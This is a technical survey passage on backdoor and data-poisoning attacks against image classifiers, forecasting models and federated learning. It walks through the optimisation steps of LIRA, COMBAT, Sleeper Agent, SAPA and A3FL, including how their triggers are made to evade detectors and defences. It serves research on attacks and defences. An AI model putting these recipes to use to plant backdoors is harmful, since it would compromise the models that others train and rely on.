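$$\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\alpha\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\beta\,\ell(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*(\theta)}(x_i)),y_t)\Big)$$

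$$\text{where}\quad \xi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\xi\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)),y_t)$$

The weights α and β are both 0.5.

This problem is bilevel in form but much easier than the one a data poisoner faces. The clean loss does not depend on ξ, so the generator that minimises the triggered loss also minimises the whole sum, and the inner and outer problems merge into a single minimisation over θ and ξ. If the generator is optimal, the step on θ can treat it as fixed, for the same reason as in Danskin's theorem.

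Doan and colleagues compare the procedure to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They describe each new trigger as a harder poisoned example for the classifier. Their formula only partly supports this comparison, because the generator's step makes triggered images easier for the current classifier to assign to the target class. The main conflict is between the classifier's two tasks, since learning a new trigger can shift the decision boundary and lower accuracy on clean images.

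Training has two stages:

1. In the first stage, the classifier trains for an epoch on clean images and on triggered images from a fixed generator. Meanwhile, a copy of the generator learns from a version of the classifier that is one trial step ahead. At the end of the epoch, the copy replaces the generator. This continues for 50 epochs.
2. In the second stage, the generator no longer changes, and the classifier continues to train on clean and triggered images.

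Doan and colleagues delay the generator's updates because training can get stuck when the updates alternate rapidly. For example, the backdoor loss may quickly reach zero while the classifier still does badly on clean images. They add the second stage because classifiers for most of their datasets need hundreds of epochs to reach full clean accuracy, even without an attack.

With ε = 0.005, or 1/200 of the pixel range, LIRA's all-to-one attacks succeeded 100% of the time on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94%, the same as for WaNet, an earlier attack that warps the image slightly and succeeded 99% of the time. In all-to-all attacks, LIRA succeeded on 94% of CIFAR-10 images and 59% of Tiny-ImageNet images, close to the clean accuracies of 94% and 58%. An all-to-all attack can't be expected to do much better than clean accuracy, since the model has to recognise an image before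 it can give the label that follows the true one.

The attacker trains the classifier until it responds to the trigger and then delivers that same classifier, so these success rates do not measure how well a learned trigger would transfer to someone else's model.

### COMBAT

An attacker who only supplies data cannot fit the victim model to the trigger in this way. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the generator together with a surrogate model and relies on the trigger to transfer to the victim. The attack is clean-label, and on CIFAR-10 it poisons 2,500 of the 5,000 images in the target class, or 5% of the whole training set.

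The algorithm repeats three steps, each time with a new small batch of training images:

1. It adds the current trigger to some of the batch's target-class images and leaves their labels unchanged.
2. It takes one training step on the surrogate, using the whole batch, as the victim's own training would.
3. It holds the surrogate fixed, adds the trigger to every image in the batch, and takes one step on the generator.

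Afterwards, the attacker discards the surrogate and uses the generator to poison the dataset. The same generator later adds the trigger to test images.

Write $G_\varphi(x)$ for the triggered image, where φ stands for the generator's parameters, and $P$ for the poisoned images in the batch. The surrogate step lowers

$$\sum_{(x,y)\notin P}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\ell(f_\theta(G_\varphi(x)),y_t)$$

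and the generator step lowers

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\Big(\ell(f_\theta(G_\varphi(x)),y_t)+\lambda_2\,\|\text{noise}\|_2+\lambda_d\,\ell(h(G_\varphi(x)),y)\Big)$$

In the generator's loss, the left-hand term is low when the surrogate assigns triggered images to the target class. The middle term keeps the noise small. The right-hand term is low when $h$, a classifier the attacker trained beforehand on clean data, still classifies the triggered image correctly. Huynh and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 0.02 and $\lambda_d$ to 0.8. They also smooth the trigger to help it evade detectors.

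The two steps minimise different functions, whereas in LIRA they share one. In the surrogate's training data, the trigger appears only on images from the target class, while the generator has to make it work on images of every class. A trigger that the surrogate associates strongly with the target class still lowers both functions.

### Drift into adversarial noise

Without the clean classifier $h$, the generator learns ordinary adversarial noise, which is easier to learn than a backdoor trigger. Its loss only measures whether the surrogate gives triggered images the target label, and such noise can achieve that. The noise also works on unpoisoned models. Huynh and colleagues measured this by testing the trigger on models trained with 5% poison and on models trained only on clean data. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10, with a PreAct-ResNet18 as the surrogate.

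| Victim model | Without the $h$ term, no poison | Without the $h$ term, 5% poison | With the $h$ term, no poison | With the $h$ term, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 91.29% | 94.72% | 6.60% | 97.73% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.54% | 93.91% | 13.66% | 98.70% |
| VGG13 | 79.81% | 93.17% | 4.61% | 97.10% |

Without the $h$ term, poisoning the training data of a PreAct-ResNet18 gained only about three points, because the noise worked almost as well on a model trained on clean data. Huynh and colleagues add that standard defences against adversarial examples can weaken this kind of trigger.

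The extra term works because it rewards noise that changes the surrogate's prediction but not the clean classifier's. The main difference between the two models is that only the surrogate has trained on poison, so the generator has to use what the surrogate learned from it. One clean classifier is largely enough because adversarial noise tends to transfer between models, so noise that does not fool $h$ will rarely fool another clean model. The 13.66% on MobileNetV2 shows that some adversarial noise remains.

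A success rate for a learned trigger therefore means little unless the trigger is also tested on an unpoisoned model. LIRA's objective has no such term. Its noise limit is about an eighth of COMBAT's, which leaves less room for adversarial noise. An attacker who delivers the finished model also may not care why the trigger works.

### COMBAT's results

With 5% poison and a noise limit of 10/255, COMBAT reached 97.73% success on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 94.58%, compared with 94.77% for an unpoisoned model. The success rate was 83.78% on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and 99.84% on CelebA, a set of face photographs. Huynh and colleagues also trained one generator for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the attacker could choose the target at test time. This version succeeded on 99.07% of images and had a clean accuracy of 92.48%.

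The COMBAT paper compares its attack with five other clean-label attacks, including a clean-label version of BadNets. In the table, "label-consistent" refers to the attack that perturbs images before stamping the trigger on them.

| Attack | 5% poison | 0.05% poison | 5% poison, noise limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.49% | 0.79% | 0.81% |
| Label-consistent | 65.69% | 0.79% | 0.47% |
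| SIG | 69.35% | 0.27% | 0.78% |
| Sleeper Agent | 60.90% | 9.06% | 10.57% |
| Narcissus | 89.09% | 47.86% | 70.12% |
| COMBAT | 97.73% | 72.31% | 83.20% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the attacker poisons only 25 images. BadNets failed with 27 images even with LPS, so COMBAT's 72.31% suggests that a learned trigger can carry more information than a fixed one. However, Huynh and colleagues raised the noise limit to 16/255 for this test, and noise of that size may fool unpoisoned models more often than the 6.60% in the earlier test.

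Narcissus, the closest competitor, optimises one noise pattern for all images on a clean surrogate. Huynh and colleagues consider it quite similar to an adversarial attack. Their comparison does not show how much of Narcissus's success depends on poisoning. It also omits the step in the original attack that makes the noise three times as strong at test time.

The trigger transferred well to most other networks. With a ResNet-type surrogate, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was above 97% for MobileNetV2 and VGG13, and 87.10% for a small vision transformer, which has a very different design. On ImageNet-10, the transformer's rate was only 23.11%. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of 13,000 images. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 images, the rate for the same kind of network was 99.77%.

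To test whether alternating matters, they also trained the generator on a fixed surrogate that had seen only clean data. At small noise limits, the alternating version had clearly higher success rates. This makes sense, because a fixed clean model gives no information about which patterns a victim would learn from poisoned data.

The comparison may still overstate the benefit of alternating. If the fixed version kept the $h$ term, its generator had to fool one clean classifier without fooling another of the same design, and these goals nearly contradict each other. A fairer test would also include a surrogate that was trained once on data poisoned with an earlier trigger and then kept fixed.

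### Forecasting models

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies alternated training to models that forecast the output of small power sources such as solar panels. The trigger is a small change in the past measurements, and the attacker wants the forecast to follow a chosen curve instead of targeting a class. The loss is the mean squared error between the forecast and this curve, plus a term that compares their distributions.

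The forecasting model first trains on clean data for 20 epochs. After that, each epoch has three steps:

1. With the generator fixed, the forecasting model learns to predict clean series correctly and to output the chosen curve when the trigger is present.
2. With the forecasting model fixed, the generator learns to produce triggers that are small and effective.
3. Poisoned examples with a high attack loss get slightly more weight in the next epoch.

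Only the reweighting step favours a higher loss, much as LPS's mask does. The other two steps work together. In one of four test cases, the backdoored model's mean squared error on clean inputs was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for a model without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested the attack without several of its other parts, but not without the alternation, so the alternation's contribution is unknown.

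### Noise that makes a dataset useless

Two availability attacks perturb a whole dataset using the same search for small perturbations, but with opposite signs. A data owner may add the noise to prevent unauthorised training, for example on photographs shared online.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, use error-minimising noise. They reverse the sign in the inner problem of adversarial training:

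$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)$$

PGD finds the noise by moving each pixel in the direction that lowers the loss. The algorithm trains a source model for a few steps, updates the noise, and repeats both steps until the model makes almost no errors on the noisy images. It limits the training between updates, probably because a fully trained model would fit the images without the noise. The owner then releases the noisy images with their correct labels.

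With ε = 8/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images fell from 94.77% to 19.93%. Noise made with this network also lowered the accuracy of others, including a DenseNet-121 (to 20.25%) and a VGG-11 (to 29.00%).

Error-maximising noise requires only half of adversarial training. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, train one model on clean data, fix its parameters θ*, and solve

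$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)$$

They run 250 PGD steps on each image and also keep the correct labels. With the same noise limit, a new ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 6.25% accuracy on clean test images, below the 10% expected from random guessing. In the same test, error-minimising noise lowered accuracy to 19.85%, and random noise only to 90.52%.

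The optimisation resembles adversarial training but has the opposite effect on the model. Fowl and colleagues point out that adversarial training keeps updating the perturbations, so the model has to classify every nearby version of an image correctly. A model trained on a poisoned dataset only has to fit one fixed version of each image.

### Why opposite signs can both work

With either sign, the noise provides a clue to the label that works on the training data but fails on clean test images. The clue differs between the two kinds of noise.

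Error-minimising noise makes the correct label easy to predict. An image of a frog with this noise has a low loss, so it produces only small gradients, and the victim model learns little about what frogs look like. Clean images lack the noise, so the model has almost no basis for recognising a frog in them.

Error-maximising noise adds features of a wrong class to an image. For example, it might give an image of a dog features that a network associates with cats. The image is still labelled "dog", so the victim model learns to associate these features with dogs. When it is later given a clean image of a cat, it detects the same features and classifies the image as "dog". Its accuracy can fall below chance because it is confidently wrong rather than uninformed.

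Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. The ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of its noisy training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without the noise, so it had learned something other than what the owner's labels describe. When they replaced the labels with the wrong classes that the noise pointed to, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The victim model also confused the same pairs of classes that the original network confused under attack.

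Poisoning noise can also be made by minimising a loss instead of maximising one. Fowl and colleagues made a class-targeted version, which minimises the loss for a chosen wrong class, with a different wrong class for each true one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while ordinary maximisation lowered it only to 36.63%. They suggest that ordinary maximisation pushes many images towards the same few classes, so the noise predicts the label poorly.

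Random noise can also work if every image in a class gets the same pattern. Huang and colleagues found that such noise kept a network from learning useful features later in training, although a victim who stopped training after about 15 epochs could avoid much of the harm. Their own noise remained effective throughout training.

The two groups disagree about whether error-maximising noise made separately for each image prevents learning. Huang and colleagues found that it did not, but they used 20 PGD steps where Fowl and colleagues used 250, which may account for part of the difference. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports that the error-maximising poison does less harm if the victim trains for fewer epochs.

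Both kinds of noise lose most of their effect when the victim has some clean data. They keep the model from learning from the affected images, but it can still learn from the clean ones. With error-minimising noise on 80% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 84.30% from training on the clean 20% alone. Fowl and colleagues found 85.34% with 10% clean images, compared with 82.30% from training on those clean images alone.

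An owner can still protect a whole class, such as all photographs of one person. Huang and colleagues added noise to the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset with more than 10,000 others. A model trained on this dataset recognised clean photographs of those people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Class-targeted error-maximising noise reduced the 16% to 8%.

### Noise that resists adversarial training

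A victim can remove much of this protection with adversarial training. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) and Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, both look for noise that withstands it. Fu and colleagues extend the error-minimising formula with a third level:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|p_i\|\le\varepsilon_p}\;\max_{\|v_i\|\le\varepsilon_v}\;\ell(f_\theta(x_i+p_i+v_i),y_i)$$

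The innermost maximum, over $v_i$, simulates the victim's defence, adversarial training, which may perturb each image by up to $\varepsilon_v$. The middle problem finds protective noise $p_i$, with limit $\varepsilon_p$, that keeps the loss low even after this perturbation. The outermost problem trains the source model. In sharpness-aware poisoning, the maximum is over the victim's parameters instead.

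The limit on the protective noise, $\varepsilon_p$, must be larger than the limit on the victim's perturbations, $\varepsilon_v$. Otherwise, the inner step can set $v_i = -p_i$ and restore the original image. The worst-case loss is then at least the loss on the clean image, so the protective noise achieves nothing. With $\varepsilon_p = 8$ and $\varepsilon_v = 4$, the inner step can cancel at most half of the largest allowed change to a pixel.

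To update the protective noise, the program finds the worst $v_i$ with PGD, holds it fixed, and takes a gradient step on $p_i$. Danskin's theorem justifies holding $v_i$ fixed when it is an exact maximiser. The program also averages the gradient over several random transformations of the image, similar to those the victim may use in training. This averaging is essential, because without it a victim who used adversarial training reached 89.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as with clean data.

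Fu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different perturbation limits, where zero means ordinary training. All the protective noise had a limit of 8/255, and they made the robust version for a victim who trains with a limit of 4/255. The error-maximising noise is class-targeted. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, so lower numbers mean better protection.

| Victim's limit | Clean data | Error-minimising noise | Error-maximising noise | Robust noise |
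|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 48.16% |

The error-maximising noise failed at a victim limit of just 1/255. The error-minimising noise still protected the data at that limit and gradually became less effective at higher limits. The robust noise held up much better, but it was less effective than error-minimising noise against ordinary training.

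Robust noise did not work against every network, and it did not work when the owner could add it to only part of the dataset. At a limit of 4/255, a DenseNet-121 trained on fully protected data reached 81.48% accuracy, close to its 83.27% on clean data. When Fu and colleagues protected 80% of the images, a ResNet-18 trained on the whole dataset reached 88.09% at the same limit. A ResNet-18 trained on only the unprotected 20% reached 79.41%, so the one trained on the whole dataset must have learned a good deal from the protected images.

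## Building poison for the worst case of the victim model

Fu and colleagues design their noise for a victim who may perturb the training images. Even without such a defence, poison that works on the attacker's surrogate can fail on the victim model. Two attacks, SAPA and A3FL, are designed to produce poison that still works when the model is unfavourable to the attacker. In SAPA, the attacker optimises the poison against small changes to the surrogate's weights that harm the attack. In A3FL, the attacker optimises it against a model that has been trained to ignore the trigger. SAPA builds on Sleeper Agent, an earlier attack that uses gradient matching.

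### Gradient matching

Adding a mislabelled image to the training set would easily teach the victim model the wrong label, but a clean-label attacker can't do this. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gets a similar effect by altering correctly labelled images so that they move the model's parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled image would. For example, this targeted attack can use slightly altered pictures of Labradors to make the victim model classify one particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador.

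Let A(θ) be the attacker's loss, here the loss on the otter photograph with the label "Labrador". Suppose the model has two parameters and the gradient of A is (3, 4). If the poisoned images produce a training gradient of (4, 3), a step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the parameters by (−0.04, −0.03). The attacker's loss then falls by about 0.04 × 3 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.24, although the victim was only fitting pictures of Labradors. A training gradient of (4, −3) would leave the attacker's loss almost unchanged, because it is perpendicular to (3, 4).

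The attacker therefore looks for perturbations that minimise the alignment loss

$$1-\frac{g_A\cdot g_P}{\|g_A\|_2\,\|g_P\|_2}$$

where $g_A$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss and $g_P$ is the training gradient of the poisoned images. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 0.96, so the alignment loss is 0.04. Geiping and colleagues match directions rather than the gradients themselves because gradient sizes vary greatly during training. For small and especially thin networks, however, they found that matching the gradients themselves could give a stronger attack.

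The algorithm has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on clean data and then keeps it fixed.
2. The attacker picks training images that already have the desired label and gives each a small random perturbation.
3. At each optimisation step, the program randomly shifts, crops or flips the images, as the victim's training program might. It then changes the perturbations to lower the alignment loss and returns them to the allowed range.
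4. The attacker repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the poison with the lowest alignment loss.

The attacker doesn't have to differentiate through training. Once the surrogate is ready, the optimisation takes about as much compute as one epoch of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, which differentiates through short stretches of training on 24 models, needs the equivalent of almost 8,900 epochs. The reduction in compute made it feasible to attack models trained on ImageNet, where gradient matching succeeded against a ResNet-34 by altering 0.1% of the images and changing each pixel value by less than 8.

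They also adapt a classical result from optimisation theory to explain why the attack can work. Each of the victim's training steps lowers the attacker's loss if the gradients of the training loss and the attacker's loss are sufficiently aligned and the step is small enough. But this condition applies to the gradient on the whole training set, at the parameters the victim model passes through. The attacker aligns only the gradient on the poisoned images, and only at the surrogate's parameters, which does not guarantee alignment during the victim's training.

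### Sleeper Agent

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, turned gradient matching into a backdoor attack. They replaced the single target image with many images from one class, the source class, each containing the trigger:

$$A(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(f_\theta(x_k+p),y_t)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are the source images, $p$ is a small colourful patch and $y_t$ is the target class. If the source class is dogs and the target class is cats, the attacker wants the victim model to classify dogs with the patch as cats. The poisoned images are faintly perturbed images of cats, correctly labelled as cats. The patch never appears in the training data, so an inspector who looks for a repeated pattern there will not find it.

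Matching gradients on a clean surrogate alone gave a success rate of only 33.95% on CIFAR-10, so Souri and colleagues added two steps. They poison the target-class images whose training gradients are largest, since these have the most influence on the model. They also retrain the surrogate on the current poison after 50, 100, 150 and 200 of the 250 optimisation steps. Without retraining, the perturbations can overfit to a model that has seen only clean data, whereas the victim model will have trained on the poison.

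The next table shows what each step adds. The surrogate and victim are both ResNet-18 networks with different random starting parameters. The attacker poisons 1% of the training set and changes no pixel by more than 16/255.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 33.95 ± 4.57% |
| With retraining | 59.42 ± 5.78% |
| With image selection | 63.49 ± 6.13% |
| With both | 85.27 ± 5.90% |

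Clean accuracy was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% without poison. The success rate counts only triggered images from the source class, so it is not comparable with the all-to-one results for BadNets or LPS. It also varies considerably with the pair of classes, which Souri and colleagues chose at random. Some classes contain large objects that dominate the image even when the patch is present.

Retraining also doubled the success rate on ImageNet, from 22% to 44%, with only 0.05% of the images poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the full attack succeeded on 24.71% of triggered images when 50 training images were poisoned and on 72.48% when 250 were. The success rate also depended on the perturbation limit. At a limit of 8/255, it was 37.32% with 1% of the training images poisoned.

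A different network design hinders transfer far more than different random starting parameters do, as the results below show for victims of three designs. The ensemble consists of four surrogates, none of them with the victim's design, and Souri and colleagues did not retrain it.

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the victim | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
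| One ResNet-18 | – | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Ensemble of other designs | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |

Transfer also depends on the direction. Poison made on VGG11 succeeded on 57.47% of triggered images with a ResNet-18 victim, compared with 31.96% in the opposite direction.

Souri and colleagues tested several defences. Training with differentially private gradient descent, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise, cut the attack's success rate to 13.14% but lowered clean accuracy to 70%. Spectral Signatures, which filters out training images with unusual internal features, affected accuracy much less but still left a success rate of 37.17%. Neural Cleanse, which is designed to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model, did not detect the backdoored class in any of their experiments.

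### Many models can fit the same poison

The bilevel formulation of poisoning assumes the attacker knows which model will result from training. In a neural network, many parameter settings fit the same training set almost equally well, and they may respond very differently to the trigger.

Suppose a model has a weight $w_1$ for the content of an image and a weight $w_2$ for the trigger, both between 0 and 1. It fits the poisoned images, which contain the trigger, if $w_1+w_2=1$. Training could then end at (0, 1), which relies on the trigger completely, or at (1, 0), which ignores it. If the attacker weakens the content to a fifth of its strength, the condition becomes $0.2w_1+w_2=1$. Since $w_1$ is at most 1, any model that fits the poison must have $w_2$ of at least 0.8. Weakening the content leaves the attacker's best outcome at a trigger weight of 1 but raises the worst from 0 to 0.8.

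He, Xu and colleagues proposed designing poison for this worst outcome in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023), the paper that introduced SAPA. Write Θ(P) for the set of models that fit the training data with poison P. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_P\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta(P)}A(\theta)$$

Optimisation theorists call this the pessimistic form of a bilevel problem, because it assumes that a follower with several equally good choices will make the one that is worst for the leader. The maximum represents bad luck for the attacker in training, not any intent by the victim, much as the perturbations in adversarial training represent inputs the defender cannot foresee.

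### A small change to the weights

Searching Θ(P) directly is impractical because an attacker finds its members by training models, and each change to the poison changes the set. He and colleagues therefore start from one surrogate, with parameters θ* that fit the current poison, and consider only models close to it:

$$\min_P\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}A(\theta^*(P)+v)$$

The vector $v$ contains a change for every weight in the network, and the limit ρ applies to the length of the whole vector. For a small ρ, the attacker's loss is nearly linear in $v$, so its worst value lies in the direction of the gradient:

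$$v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla A(\theta^*)}{\|\nabla A(\theta^*)\|_2}$$

If the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5. With ρ = 0.05, dividing the gradient by 5 and multiplying by 0.05 gives $v$ = (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05. The attacker's loss rises by about 0.03 × 3 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.25. Without the division, $v$ would be (0.15, 0.20), and its length would be five times the limit.

Moving from the surrogate's weights to the worst nearby weights raises the attacker's loss by about ρ times the length of the gradient, so SAPA penalises poison whose success depends on precise weights. Suppose one candidate gives the attacker a loss of 0.10 on the surrogate and a gradient of length 5, while a second gives a loss of 0.15 and a gradient of length 1. An attacker who looks only at the surrogate's loss would choose the first. At ρ = 0.05, the worst nearby loss is about 0.35 for the first and 0.20 for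 the second, so SAPA selects the second.

The backdoor version combines this with Sleeper Agent's gradient matching:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on data that include the current poison.
2. The attacker calculates the gradient of A on triggered source images and uses it to find $v$.
3. The attacker calculates the gradient of A again, this time at θ* + $v$.
4. The attacker changes the perturbations so that the poisoned images' training gradient points in the direction of this new gradient.

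If $v$ were the exact, unique maximiser, the gradient at θ* + $v$ would be the gradient of the worst-case loss, by Danskin's theorem. Poison aligned with this gradient therefore moves the model towards parameters around which the backdoor works reliably, rather than parameters at which it works only on the surrogate. In practice $v$ comes from a single linear step, so the result is approximate, as with FGSM.

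SAPA optimises the poison and the weight change $v$ in opposite directions on the same function, A, so this part of it is a true min-max problem. The full problem is still bilevel because the surrogate is trained to minimise a different function, the loss on the training set, where the poisoned images have correct labels.

### Sharpness in training and in poisoning

He and colleagues borrowed the weight change from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method intended to help models do well on new data. SAM solves

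$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+v)$$

where L is the ordinary training loss. It finds $v$ with the same one-step formula, calculates the training gradient at θ + $v$, and applies that gradient to θ. A minimum is "sharp" if small weight changes raise the loss steeply and "flat" if they hardly matter, and SAM favours flat ones. In SAPA, the attacker's loss takes the place of L and the poison takes the place of θ as the thing to be optimised. The victim may train in the ordinary way, without SAM.

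Adversarial weight perturbation applies the same idea to adversarial training. It perturbs both the inputs and the weights to raise the loss, then updates the weights to lower it. This is meant to make robustness on the training images carry over to test images. The method usually limits the weight change in each layer in proportion to the size of that layer's weights.

Sharpness measured with a single fixed limit ρ for the whole network can depend on how the network stores a function, as well as on the function itself. The proportional limit reduces this dependence. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by another weight. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, but adding 0.05 to the last weight raises the output by 5% with the first pair and by 50% with the second.

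The region around θ* also differs from the set Θ(P) that it replaces. Some of the nearby models may fit the poisoned data badly, so the attacker may be guarding against models that no victim would end up with. A victim who starts from different random parameters will usually end far outside the region, and a network with a different architecture does not have the same set of weights. The approximation therefore assumes that poison which tolerates small weight changes also tolerates large ones. No theorem guarantees this, so the case for SAPA depends on experiments.

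### SAPA's backdoor results

He et al. compared SAPA with Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and 1% poisoned images. The table also includes the success rates Souri et al. measured for Sleeper Agent at the same perturbation limits.

| Limit | Sleeper Agent, measured by Souri and colleagues | Sleeper Agent, measured by He and colleagues | SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 85.27% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
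| 8/255 | 37.32% | 31.5% | 49.3% |

At 16/255, SAPA reduced the attack's failure rate on triggered images from 9.1% to 1.9%. This gain of 7.2 percentage points is only slightly larger than the 5.6-point difference between the two groups' results for Sleeper Agent. The gain is more reliable than that difference because it comes from a comparison within one paper, but the variation between class pairs makes a gain of this size uncertain. The 17.8-point gain at 8/255 is stronger evidence because it is about three times the difference between the two groups' baselines at that limit.

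The improvement is plausible because the victim model starts from different random parameters even when it shares the surrogate's architecture. Changing the surrogate's weights doesn't reproduce that variation, but it can keep the poison from fitting one set of parameters too closely. Souri and colleagues had already tried a more direct remedy, making poison on several independently trained surrogates. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks raised Sleeper Agent's success rate from 63.49% to 74.81% without retraining, but only from 85.27% to 88.45% with retraining.

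An ensemble uses models that training actually produces, but the attacker has to train each of them. SAPA's weight change requires only one extra gradient of the attacker's loss each time the attacker recalculates $v$. The attacker could also combine the two methods by finding a separate $v$ for each model in the ensemble.

### Transfer to other networks

The abstract of the published SAPA paper lists the victim's network design among the uncertainties that the attack addresses. The results for VGG11 are hard to interpret, though, because He et al. report Sleeper Agent's success rate as 85.8% in one comparison and 31.9% in another without explaining the difference.

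Souri and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason. Their figure for VGG11 was 75.15% when the surrogate was also a VGG11, or 86.60% in a separate comparison with other class pairs. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, it was 31.96%, almost exactly the lower of He and colleagues' two figures. The higher figure may therefore come from poison made on VGG11 and the lower one from poison transferred from ResNet-18. This inference conflicts with He and colleagues' statement that they made all their poison on ResNet-18. If the inference is right, a comparison with the 85.8% baseline does not measure transfer between designs.

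He et al. also apply the weight change to targeted poisoning and to untargeted poisoning with error-minimising noise. They tested the attack against adversarial training only in the untargeted case, so the test does not show whether a SAPA backdoor would survive it.

### A global model that keeps changing

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a participant, usually called a client, does not have to guess the victim's design or parameters, because clients receive the current shared model. The problem is instead that honest clients' updates can weaken the backdoor, both when the server combines them with the attacker's and after the attack ends.

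If the server gives ten clients' updates equal weight in its average, and a compromised client raises one model weight from 0 to 1 while the other nine leave it at 0, the shared weight becomes 0.1. A backdoor that works perfectly on the attacker's copy may therefore fail on the shared model. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) reports this problem with earlier attacks. One of them, F3BA, had a 100% success rate on triggered images in the compromised client's own model as soon as the attack began, but a rate below 20% in the shared model during the first few rounds.

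The attacker can't predict the honest updates exactly, because they depend on other clients' private data and on the server's rule for combining them. Zhang and colleagues instead imagine that the server knows the trigger and trains the shared model to ignore it, then look for a trigger that works even on that model. They call this method "adversarial training-like".

### The A3FL algorithm

Let $\theta_t$ be the shared model in round $t$ and $x\oplus\delta$ an image with the trigger δ. The attacker solves

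$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(f_{\theta_t}(x\oplus\delta),y_t)+\lambda\,\ell(f_{\theta'}(x\oplus\delta),y_t)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad\theta'=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus\delta),y)\Big]$$

The $t$ in the label $y_t$ stands for "target", not for the round. The first term of the attacker's objective is low if the trigger works on the current shared model. The second is low if the trigger works on θ', a copy of that model after simulated backdoor unlearning, which trains the copy to give triggered images their true labels. The weight λ balances the two terms.

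When the server selects a compromised client, the attack runs as follows:

1. The client copies the shared model to create θ'.
2. It draws a batch of its own training images and takes several gradient steps on the trigger, with both models fixed, so that both assign the triggered images to the target class.
3. It takes one gradient step on θ', with the trigger fixed, so that θ' gives the triggered images their true labels.
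4. It repeats steps two and three with new batches.
5. It adds the finished trigger to part of its training data, trains its copy of the shared model on the result, and sends the update to the server.

The attacker uses θ' only to design the trigger and never sends it to the server. If several compromised clients take part in the same round, one of them designs the trigger and all of them use it.

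The simulated unlearning must not go too far. If θ' became immune to every possible trigger, it would give the attacker no useful information, and optimising the trigger against it could weaken the trigger on the current model. Zhang and colleagues therefore set λ to a fixed coefficient, λ₀, multiplied by the cosine similarity between θ' and the shared model $\theta_t$, so θ' has less influence on the trigger as it moves away from $\theta_t$.

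### The losses on either side

A3FL alternates between two optimisation steps, as adversarial training does, but the steps optimise different functions. The attacker minimises the loss for the target class, while the simulated unlearning minimises the loss for the true class. With many classes, both losses can fall at the same time.

Suppose the trigger is on a picture of a frog and the target class is "truck". At one stage, θ' assigns a probability of 0.05 to "frog", 0.05 to "truck" and 0.90 to "deer", so the loss is about 3.0 for either label. Later, it assigns 0.45 each to "frog" and "truck" and 0.10 to "deer", so both losses fall to about 0.8. Both sides have gained, so the game is not zero-sum.

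In a strict min-max version, θ' would instead maximise the loss for "truck", which it could do by classifying every triggered image as a deer. That would not restore the true labels. Zhang and colleagues take their form of unlearning from existing defences, so it represents a realistic defender better than the strict version would.

The trigger update treats θ' as fixed. As in BETA training, Danskin's theorem does not justify this, because the two sides optimise different losses. A complete gradient would also include the trigger's effect on the unlearning.

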